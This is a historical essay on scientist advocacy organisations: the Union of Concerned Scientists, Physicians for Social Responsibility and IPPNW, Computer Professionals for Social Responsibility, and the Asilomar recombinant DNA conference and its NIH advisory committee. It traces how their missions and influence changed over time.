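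The new priority also affected what the organisation said about reactors. In 1979 its deputy director, Carla Johnston, told students that the risks of nuclear plants justified eventually shutting them down, as The Harvard Crimson (1979) reported. Years later, the director of its nuclear safety project testified to Congress that global warming was the Union of Concerned Scientists' "foremost concern" and that the organisation neither opposed nor supported nuclear power. He said more reactors could help address global warming but had significant safety and security risks.

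During George W. Bush's presidency the union accused officials of distorting science for political reasons, and scientific integrity became a subject in its own right. It now also has a Center for Science and Democracy, which works on elections. The centre has studied ballots and voter instructions from eight counties in five closely contested states, and is helping election officials in three states improve theirs. The union reasons that a government that serves only the powerful will ignore science.

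The 1968 statement called for work on environmental problems, so the organisation's work on climate and farming counts as broadening its original purpose. That case is harder to make for its work on ballot design, which has little to do with any danger that physicists or biologists created.

*Science Won't Be Silenced* (2025), the annual report of the Union of Concerned Scientists, shows that the organisation spent $43.4 million on its programmes in the year to September 2025. Global security, the programme that covers nuclear weapons, received $5.8 million, or about 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for climate and energy. The nuclear share would be a little higher if the climate and energy figure includes some work on reactor safety. Nuclear risk, the organisation's founding problem, is no longer central to its work but still has staff and money, since $5.8 million is more than the *Bulletin*'s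 entire annual revenue.

### A hundred thousand donors

In the early 2000s, Shaw writes, the union had a budget of nearly $10 million, about half of it from foundations and 40 percent from members. By 2009 it had 80,000 members, a staff of 130 and a budget of almost $20 million. Physics Today's *In profile* (2009) describes that budget as triple its size at the start of the decade. The union now has more than 100,000 supporters. In fiscal 2025, individuals supplied 86.6 percent of its donor revenue, including gifts in wills, and foundations supplied 13.2 percent. It accepts no corporate or government grants. Operating revenue was $54.5 million, including a one-off federal tax credit of $3.4 million left over from the pandemic.

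The union does not appear to depend on any single donor. More than 15,000 people give monthly, and members' gifts are unrestricted, so the union can spend them on its nuclear weapons work even if most donors care more about the climate. That freedom is valuable because foundations have started and stopped funding work in this field.

But small donors also have influence when there are many of them, as the March of Dimes found in the 1950s. They give when they are alarmed. The union's budget grew fastest while it was fighting the Bush administration, and one supporter quoted in the annual report began giving during Donald Trump's first term because of his attacks on science. In 2025 the union raised money for a Science Emergency Fund. The union loses access to government under a hostile president, but the conflict can bring in money, which gives it a financial reason to keep the quarrel going.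 There is no direct evidence that this has changed its judgement, but Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts this kind of pressure.

### Marburger's objection

John Marburger, Bush's science adviser and a frequent target of the union, told the journal *Science* for its 2009 profile of the group (excerpted in *Physics Today*) that many of the union's statements were "perverse oversimplifications of complex issues". He added that it was "hard, maybe impossible, for an advocacy organization to be entirely science-based".

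The Union of Concerned Scientists generally answers such criticism by saying that it works as scientists do. In its account of its own history, it says that it shares information and lets "our findings guide our conclusions". Kendall argued that opportunities are also lost when scientists do not speak out.

Neither reply quite answers Marburger. Findings cannot determine which subjects an organisation should study or how much risk people should accept. Hobson's experiments could show when cladding became brittle, but not whether the country should stop licensing reactors. Marburger was right about that, though the same limit applies to a science adviser who defends a president's policies. His charge of oversimplification, however, concerns facts, and one would have to check it claim by claim. On reactor cooling, the union's wording was too strong, but its main technical complaints held up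 well. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether advocacy makes people trust scientists less.

### Access from Bush to Trump

The Union of Concerned Scientists could work through Congress even when the Bush White House was hostile. It says it helped persuade legislators to cut funding for a nuclear waste reprocessing programme, which it opposed because reprocessing separates plutonium that could be used in weapons. Officials were more sympathetic under Barack Obama. The union claims that its expertise informed the Senate's approval of the New START treaty and that it helped bring in federal limits on vehicle emissions. Its daily briefings during the Fukushima reactor disaster in 2011 are better evidence of its credibility than either claim, because they drew as many as 125 reporters.

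The union's access to federal agencies shrank sharply in Trump's second term. Its 2025 annual report says that the people who had restrained the president in his first term "are gone". The union sued over the removal of climate information from government websites, and joined a suit challenging an official climate report written by people who reject the scientific consensus. The administration then moved to dissolve the group that wrote the report. The union also organised a letter to Congress defending science, which 56 scientific societies signed.

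The union's largest nuclear success of the year came when Congress expanded compensation for people made ill by the production and testing of nuclear weapons. Another 125,000 people became eligible, and the union says $8 billion is available. The union had worked with partners on the expansion for nearly five years. In its annual report, it says its supporters made it possible to "secure" the money, but the affected communities had campaigned for much longer, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had championed the measure.

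The union has also turned to the states. It testified for a Nevada resolution supporting the moratorium on nuclear tests, and the state assembly passed the resolution unanimously. It also contributed to new energy laws in California, Maine and Massachusetts. States can do a great deal about power stations and cars but very little about the nuclear arsenal, so losing access in Washington harms the union's oldest work more than its newer programmes. Its board still includes William Reilly, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush, and Peter Bradford, a former member of the NRC, but both men left those posts more than thirty years ago.

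## Doctors and computer scientists against nuclear war

While the Union of Concerned Scientists was holding its campus teach-ins in the early 1980s, doctors and computing researchers were also organising against nuclear war. The computing researchers' group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), borrowed part of its name and most of its structure from the doctors' group, Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). PSR still exists, and the international movement it belongs to launched the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. CPSR moved on to privacy and internet policy, and dissolved in 2013.

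### Counting the doctors left in Boston

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) grew out of a study group that met at the home of Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's archive catalogue, *Physicians for Social Responsibility Records*, it dates to 1961, and its founders saw preventing nuclear war as "a new area of preventive medicine". Doctors try to prevent what they cannot treat, so the founders set out to show that doctors could not treat the casualties of a nuclear war.

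A set of papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 1962 described what thermonuclear bombs on Boston would do to the people of Massachusetts. Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Bernard Lown calculated that the attack would kill or injure most of the city's physicians, leaving more than 1,000 injured people for each doctor who could still work. A doctor who spent ten minutes with each patient and worked twenty hours a day would need over a week to see them all once.

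In the 1980s the group toured cities giving talks that used this method. Speakers described a bomb of a given size exploding over the centre of the city they were in. They moved outwards in rings, from the area where nobody would survive to the suburbs where people would have burns, broken bones and radiation sickness. Then they compared the number of burn victims with the number of specialised burn beds. The whole United States had fewer than 2,000 of these beds.

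The doctors described how bad a nuclear war would be, which kept them close to what they knew, and they took their figures for blast and heat largely from the government's own publications. But they did not estimate how likely such a war was. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept every figure and still argue that fear of such a war kept the peace.

The argument was stronger against plans that assumed doctors could cope. The Pentagon wanted civilian hospitals to agree to treat military casualties from a war with the Soviet Union. PSR Wisconsin's *History* says that its members helped to persuade hospitals in Madison and the University of Wisconsin's medical school to refuse, on the stated grounds that such a war would probably become nuclear and that treatment would then be futile. This is the chapter's own account, and it is careless about dates, since it gives the chapter's founding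 as 1983 but credits its members with a city resolution of 1981. Even so, it describes a specific decision whose stated reason was PSR's own argument.

### A defunct name and a reactor accident

PSR went dormant during the Vietnam War, according to *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, a short history on the physician Henry Abraham's website. The 1963 test ban had probably also made its subject seem less urgent. In 1978 Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician working in Boston, proposed a new medical organisation. Richard Feinbloom, who had been PSR's secretary, came to the first meeting and suggested using the old name instead. Some of the people who had written the 1962 papers also returned. The revived PSR could use its old name, its published work and the experience of a few earlier members, even though, unlike the National Woman's Party, it had not kept a small group active in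 the intervening years.

The revived group's first big success owed a lot to luck. It placed an advertisement in the *New England Journal* about the medical dangers of nuclear power, and the issue came out the day after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979. An encyclopedia article on the group, *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, credits the advertisement with 500 new members but reports that membership rose from 300 to 5,000 in two weeks, so most of the new members must have joined because of the accident. Under Ronald Reagan the group concentrated on nuclear war. Caldicott, its president until 1983, has said it had 23,000 doctors in those years.

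Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) has a much smaller presence now. InfluenceWatch's *Physicians for Social Responsibility* gives its 2021 revenue as $2.2 million, less than the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* received in fiscal 2025, and classes it as an environmentalist group. SF Bay PSR, one of the largest chapters, counts 24 chapters across the country. PSR's 2025 annual report names climate change, nuclear weapons and public health as its main subjects. PSR has broadened its mission rather than drifted from it, because nuclear weapons are still a main subject and toxic pollution is a natural one for doctors. But if PSR had been the whole doctors' movement, the movement's later history would look rather like that of other American groups that lost their audience when the Cold War ended.

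### A prize shared with a Soviet deputy minister

In December 1980 Lown and a few American colleagues met three Soviet doctors in Geneva and agreed to form International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of national groups with PSR as its American member. The senior Soviet partner was Yevgeny Chazov, a cardiologist who had treated Leonid Brezhnev and was a deputy health minister. His position gave the Americans access that no independent Soviet doctor could have offered. In 1982, for example, Soviet television broadcast an hour-long discussion of nuclear war between doctors from the two countries.

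By 1985 IPPNW reported about 135,000 members in 41 countries. It won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the Norwegian committee praised it for "spreading authoritative information" about nuclear war. Then it emerged that Chazov had signed a letter in 1973 denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Conservative politicians in West Germany asked the committee to withdraw the prize, but it refused. Critics also pointed out that IPPNW was pressing for a halt to nuclear tests just when the Soviet Union had stopped testing and the United States had not.

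Lown answered that IPPNW worked only on nuclear war and could not survive if it took up human rights as well. The Federation of American Scientists had made the opposite choice over Sakharov and lost its Soviet contacts for three years as a result. Lown's choice damaged IPPNW's credibility with people who already distrusted Soviet peace campaigns, but it did not weaken the medical findings, most of which American doctors had published in 1962, long before Chazov was involved.

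Two national leaders spoke generously of IPPNW's influence. IPPNW quotes David Lange, the New Zealand prime minister who closed his country's ports to nuclear-armed ships, as saying that it "made medical reality a part of political reality". Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in his 1987 book *Perestroika* that no serious politician had the right to ignore the doctors' conclusions. But Lange's party already had a strong anti-nuclear wing, and Gorbachev had an interest in praising a movement that one of his officials helped to lead. IPPNW also joined the protests at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which closed in 1991. However, Kazakhs had organised those protests, and the republic's government had its own reasons to close the site as the Soviet Union broke up.

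### The ban treaty

IPPNW kept working on nuclear weapons after the Cold War. With groups of lawyers and peace campaigners, it lobbied for a ruling by the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. In 2005, after a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician who had been IPPNW's co-president, proposed a campaign like the one that had produced the 1997 ban on landmines. IPPNW's Australian affiliate did much of the early work, and the campaign began in Melbourne in 2007 as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

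ICAN soon became a coalition of several hundred organisations, most of which have nothing to do with medicine. It borrowed from the landmine campaign a focus on what a weapon does to people and a willingness to write a treaty without the countries that rely on it. The doctors' old method suited this approach. At conferences that Norway, Mexico and Austria held in 2013 and 2014, experts described to diplomats what a nuclear explosion would do and how little relief anyone could offer. Ira Helfand, a PSR doctor, had meanwhile extended the argument from one city to the world's food supply, estimating that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could put two billion people at risk of starvation.

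In July 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Diplomats also deserve credit for the treaty, since more than 120 states took part in the negotiations at the United Nations and a small core group, including Austria and Mexico, drove the process. ICAN's influence is still easy to trace, because doctors proposed the campaign, it argued for a ban without the nuclear powers, and governments adopted one.

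The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow other countries to station them on their territory. Most had already promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the newer obligations are the ban on hosting and the duty to help people harmed by nuclear weapons.

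The first conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members agreed by consensus on a political declaration, nine decisions and an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund and did not settle how to finance the help in the longer term. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW (2026), addressed the delegates on 3 December, although Finland, a NATO member, has not joined the treaty. She began by describing what medicine does when there is no cure.

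No state that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them, and none has dismantled a warhead because of it. In a message to the conference, reported in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that nuclear risks were rising. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does include the United States, Russia and China, did no better in 2026, when disputes stymied its review conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Supporters of the ban say that it works slowly, by making the weapons harder to defend in public. That may be true, but five years is too short to test it.

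### Launching on a computer's warning

In 1981 Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked his colleagues over the office network whether they were as worried about nuclear war as he was. He had earlier helped to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he recalls that sending the message took some nerve because nobody there discussed politics at work, and that several people told him he had no business raising it. Others joined him in a discussion group. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* dates the group to October 1981 and CPSR itself to 1982.

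Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) were afraid that a computer error would start a nuclear war. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed, so that the enemy cannot destroy them in their silos. A missile took about thirty minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and radar could confirm an attack only about halfway through the flight. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist active in CPSR, explained how a false warning could arise. He had presented parts of an early version at a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW).

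His main example was the night of 3 June 1980, when screens at the American bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed missiles coming from submarines and then from the Soviet Union. About 100 bomber crews got orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers called off the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The cause was a faulty chip in a communications computer. To test its lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same form as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it began replacing the zeros with random digits. The designers had left out the standard error checks.

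Borning did not think that the United States had been close to launching. The officers noticed that the screens disagreed, and the procedures called for confirmation from a separate system. He worried that the same mistake might happen during a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it and each side would be watching the other's bombers. Nobody could test the system in those conditions without creating a crisis.

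### Software that nobody could test

Reagan's missile defence programme gave CPSR a much larger target for criticism. Physicists had mostly argued about lasers, rockets and decoys, but the system would also need software to track thousands of objects, pick out the warheads and assign weapons to them. CPSR's most useful ally on this was David Parnas, a software engineer who was not a pacifist and had worked for years on software for military aircraft. He sat on the programme's advisory panel on computing until he resigned in June 1985.

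Parnas set out his reasons in eight essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). An engineer can trust a bridge after testing it at a few loads, because a small change in the load makes a small change in how the bridge behaves. But a program can be in an enormous number of states, and one wrong digit may change its behaviour completely, so a thousand successful tests do not guarantee the next result. In practice, programmers make large programs reliable by using them and repairing what goes wrong. Parnas gave the example of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam and had debugging notes on their walls.

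Programmers would have no chance to repair a missile defence's software in use, because its first real use would be a nuclear war that might last an hour. The software would face warheads and decoys whose behaviour the programmers could only guess, and it would run on a network that the enemy was trying to destroy. Simulations would rest on the same guesses. Parnas concluded that even if somebody wrote a program that worked, nobody would have good reason to believe that it did.

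Supporters of the programme replied that no law of computer science rules out a reliable program that cannot be tested in wartime, and that the telephone network already ran on tens of millions of lines of code. The first point is correct but does not quite contradict Parnas, whose claim was about how confident anyone could be that the software would work. The telephone example supports his case more than theirs, because telephone engineers could watch their software handle real calls every day and correct it.

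Making these arguments was professionally risky because the Defense Department paid for much of American computer science. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history drawn from CPSR's papers and interviews with its leaders, reports that some members lost professional opportunities and that a major computing conference refused the group a booth. Finn and DuPont think CPSR gained credibility from its willingness to question the quality of its own profession's work.

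It is much harder to show that CPSR changed what the government did. According to Finn and DuPont, the missile defence programme cost $22 billion over eight years. A parallel military programme in artificial intelligence, which CPSR also opposed, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, but the physicists' objections, the expense and the end of the Soviet Union would be enough to explain that without any influence from CPSR.

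### From missiles to privacy

CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988 and 1989, in 21 chapters, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Its early foundation grants had run out before the general fall in peace funding after 1991, and the group risked being unable to pay its staff. When its executive director, Gary Chapman, left, it could not afford to replace him immediately.

CPSR had already begun to work on civil liberties, more or less by accident. In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted some variety in the newsletter and were receiving good articles on the subject. In 1988 CPSR published a critical report on the FBI's national crime database, and the bureau dropped a proposed feature for tracking people who had not been charged with any crime. CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later wrote that the report had received public credit for the decision. This is better evidence of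 influence than anything in CPSR's record on nuclear weapons.

In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which software entrepreneurs had set up to defend liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 to work on the same subject. It was the largest gift CPSR ever received and probably saved it from collapse. The next newsletter hardly mentioned the group's old concerns, and reprinted the foundation's mission statement. The grant determined what CPSR's staff worked on, but it did not stop CPSR from publicly attacking a marketing database from Lotus, the company that one of the foundation's founders had started.

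The founders noticed this change, and many of them disliked it. Lucy Suchman, one of the first members, wrote in 1991 that people alternately called it "drift" and "development". Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, with arguments that needed no knowledge of computing. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on computer reliability because the military still depended on computers that could fail. The change was gradual and followed the available money. "Drift" was the right word, judged by whether the founding problem still got staff and money.

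The new work did well outside CPSR, though none of its offshoots worked mainly on nuclear weapons. Marc Rotenberg, who ran CPSR's Washington office, led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR and another charity launched in 1994. It became a leading privacy group. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery took over a conference on computers, freedom and privacy that CPSR had started in 1991. CPSR also obtained $5,000 for the first meeting of Privacy International. Chapman took a project on the peaceful uses of technology with him to Texas. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* lists several more offshoots.

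One of the offshoots, the Public Sphere Project, published the notice of CPSR's dissolution, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*. The notice gave two reasons: hundreds or thousands of other organisations now dealt with the misuse of computers, and the age of membership organisations seemed to be over. It added that the danger of launch on warning was "probably still pertinent". Records that the National Security Archive (2019) obtained support this, showing that one administration after another kept the option of a prompt launch despite criticism from its own officials.

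### Why only the doctors left a successor

Ornstein blames the fall of the Berlin Wall for undoing CPSR, but the doctors in PSR faced the same change. He also thinks that copying PSR's system of local chapters may have been a mistake. There are doctors in every town, whereas computing researchers in the 1980s were concentrated around Boston and San Francisco, and he could not think of anyone who would join in Montana. That helps to explain why CPSR was small, though a small group in two cities could still have kept a nuclear programme going.

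PSR's argument was easier to reuse than CPSR's. It described what a nuclear bomb would do to a city, and anyone could repeat it about a different city thirty years later. CPSR's best argument was about a particular system, and people lost interest in it when the government scaled the system down. CPSR's argument about false warnings remained as good as ever, but it depended on technical details of military computers that outsiders found hard to get, and there was no new proposal to attack.

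Computing also changed far more than medicine did. In 1982 a computer scientist who worried about the social effects of computers would think of weapons. Ten years later the internet had produced problems closer to CPSR members' daily work, and rich people willing to pay for solutions. PSR members also took up new subjects, climate and pollution, but the doctors had a second organisation, IPPNW, which kept working on nuclear weapons and had affiliates in dozens of countries. When American interest faded, Australians and a Malaysian could start a new campaign. CPSR's nuclear work focused on American military programmes, and it had no partner abroad to take that work over.

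It also mattered who did the work. At CPSR, volunteers with other careers did most of the nuclear analysis, while the 1990 funding paid for professional work on privacy. The project that became strong enough to leave was naturally one with an office, a budget and someone like Rotenberg to run it. This fits Michels's prediction that an organisation's goals are more likely to shift once paid staff take over, although Rotenberg and his colleagues believed in their cause and pursued it well. ICAN also had a small paid staff, but IPPNW had set it up to work on the problem that IPPNW was founded to address.

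## The Asilomar scientists and the federal DNA committee

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in the 1970s got a detailed government policy faster than any of the nuclear groups did. In July 1974 they called for a halt to some of their own experiments, and two years later the United States had safety rules for the whole field. But they never set up an organisation to continue their work, and by 1977 many of them were asking Congress not to legislate on it.

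### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Researchers copied recombinant DNA by putting it into bacteria, which reproduce it each time they divide. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned him to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, explain that Pollack feared the experiment could cause cancer in people. A laboratory worker might swallow the altered bacteria, which could multiply, spread to other people or pass the virus's genes to hardier bacteria. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might escape in the same way.

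Nobody knew how likely this was. Millions of people had received early polio vaccine that contained SV40 and showed no sign of extra cancers, though the evidence was thin. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth through a cotton plug. Berg postponed the bacterial part of his experiment that autumn.

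### The voluntary halt

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen had used it to combine two pieces of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants decided, in about half an hour, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request.

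The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at MIT for a day in April 1974. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile work.

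According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the experiments and most of those relied on the same funder. Britain's Medical Research Council had a working party on the question within months, and the French research agency imposed a similar halt when it reviewed grants that summer.

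### Three and a half days in California

About 150 scientists from 13 countries, chosen by Berg, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, warned them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The scientists at Asilomar found it hard to agree. On the second day a working group proposed an elaborate set of restrictions, and Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut infections, asked which of its members had experience with the organisms that cause such infections. The members admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the halt, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months.

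Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed "biological containment" as a way forward. Researchers would use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, so safety would no longer depend entirely on people avoiding mistakes. The lawyers who spoke on the third evening also put pressure on the scientists. One described the lawsuits that an accident could bring and suggested that the secretary of labour might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this pressure made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

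The organisers spent that night drafting a statement that allowed most work to resume under safeguards. All but four or five people accepted it just before lunch on the last day. Cohen voted against it because he had not seen the final wording. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. None of the nuclear groups can show such a short path from its own proposal to a government decision.

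### Matching precautions to risks

The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They applied the principle from Asilomar that containment should match an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible, and they combined two scales.

Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice in microbiology, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so air leaked in rather than out. P4, which laboratories already used for the deadliest known germs, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

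Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which colonises the human gut poorly. EK2 required a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

Researchers could sometimes use a lower level on one scale if they used a higher level on the other. For example, cloning random fragments of DNA from monkeys or people required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because such DNA seemed the most likely to contain something that could infect humans. DNA from frogs or fish required less containment. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin. The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal funding, so companies were free to ignore them.

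Other countries wrote their own rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response, reports that the European Science Foundation recommended the British rules in the autumn of 1976, while the molecular biologists' own advisers wanted to let each country choose.

### Lobbying against a law

The scientists had expected Asilomar to calm the public. Instead, as Time's *Doomsday* described, it led to alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. By 1977 Kennedy was sponsoring a bill to create a federal commission to regulate the research. According to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, the commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories, and offenders could have been fined up to $10,000 a day.

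In June 1977, four years after the first letter from the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, 137 participants in the same conference signed another. This time they warned Congress that restrictive laws could deny society the benefits of the research, and pointed out that four years of experience had given no sign of actual harm. The American Society for Microbiology and several universities joined the lobbying. The lobbyists had excellent access to Congress. In 1978 The Harvard Crimson reported that the chairman of the House commerce committee had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill, though he then accepted a different one from the chairman of his health subcommittee.

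Congress passed none of these bills, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance. The lobbying was only part of the reason. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) also cites animosity between the two House chairmen as a cause. Kennedy's side and the House disagreed about whether local governments could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and new evidence was weakening the case for any law.

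### The evidence that changed their minds

Specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics by accident. A bacterium needs many genes working together to cause disease in the gut, and K-12 had been adapting to laboratories for half a century. They were less sure that it could never pass a new gene to a hardier strain. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches that animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot. A bacterium carrying a random piece of animal DNA would therefore rarely make a working animal protein.

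NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested the original fear more directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, because even a tiny dose infects a mouse. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Some of the purified recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected it, as did bacterial viruses carrying polyoma DNA, but much less readily than polyoma itself. After the results came out in 1979, critics cited these infections as proof that recombinant DNA could carry disease by a new route, which was a fair point about injections. The result was reassuring about the danger Pollack had described, a tumour virus reaching people through their gut bacteria, though it covered only one virus.

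Several of the people who had raised the alarm now thought they had overstated it. Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist, had sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in 1974 calling for tighter restrictions. His laboratory then built one of the weakened strains, and in April 1977 he told NIH that he thought work with K-12 posed almost no danger to people. Watson said publicly that he regretted signing the letter. Berg was more cautious. According to Distillations, he said in a television interview in March 1977 that it had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

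The guidelines stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978, partly because the 1976 version lacked a clear procedure for revision. NIH then relaxed them in stages, exempting many experiments and leaving most reviews to local committees. Even so, Singer complained in 1979 that the federal committee was starting to look like a "ponderous" regulator. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish it and make the rules voluntary. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

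These scientists had an obvious interest in finding their own work safe. But the gut specialists at Falmouth had less at stake, Curtiss had to contradict his own memorandum, and fifty years of experiments have produced no known epidemic. According to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), one of their committees found in 1987 that releasing engineered organisms posed no unique environmental hazards either. Fredrickson does not hold these findings against the original warning, because nobody had the evidence in 1975.

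The scientists had shown no wish to create an advocacy organisation even when they were most worried, and by the early 1980s one would have had little left to warn about. Berg's group was a temporary committee of the Academy, NIH was the main funder of Asilomar, and the 1974 letter had asked the government to take over. Officials therefore did the work that an organisation's staff might have done. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his time between 1976 and 1978. Most of Asilomar's participants went back to doing the research, which outside critics, including Science for the People and later the Council for Responsible Genetics, kept questioning.

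### A committee in search of a subject

By 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had nearly finished its original task and, like the March of Dimes after the polio vaccine, it found a new one. In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that the committee might review attempts to put new genes into people, and the committee began planning these reviews in 1983. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had already caused a scandal in 1980 by treating two patients this way in Israel and Italy without authorisation, and NIH had restricted his grants for three years.

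The surgeon Steven Rosenberg describes the committee's first big test in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. He had proposed treating patients with cells carrying an added gene, which served only as a marker for tracking the cells. In October 1988 the director of NIH refused to act on a split vote in his favour. The committee looked at more data and approved the proposal in December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, then sued over the quality of the review, and Rosenberg did not treat the first patient until May 1989. The first authorised attempt to treat a disease with a new gene followed in 1990.

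The committee's main advantage was that it met in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed applications in private. But the FDA had legal power over new treatments and was gaining expertise. In 1996 another NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee. Opponents included the American Society for Microbiology, which had lobbied against federal legislation in the 1970s. In 1999 the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer in a gene therapy trial, brought closer scrutiny of the field.

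As gene therapy became more routine, fewer trials seemed to need a national debate. Finch and Gostin (2026) write in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* that the committee reviewed only about 1 percent of proposals under rules adopted in 2016. In 2019 NIH replaced it with a panel that discussed new biotechnologies in general but reviewed no individual trials. Its members learned in May 2025 that the government was closing the panel to improve efficiency, and they met for the last time on 29 September.

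A government committee carried on the scientists' idea for half a century, with secure funding and no need to raise money. But it depended on officials, who could change its purpose or close it. Gostin and Finch now argue that the country still needs a public forum of this kind, although Gostin chaired a 2013 review that recommended a smaller role for the old committee.

### What the agenda left out

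Walters presents Asilomar and the committee as successful self-government, in which scientists warned of a danger before anyone was hurt, accepted limits, and loosened them as they learned more. The record supports him on laboratory safety.

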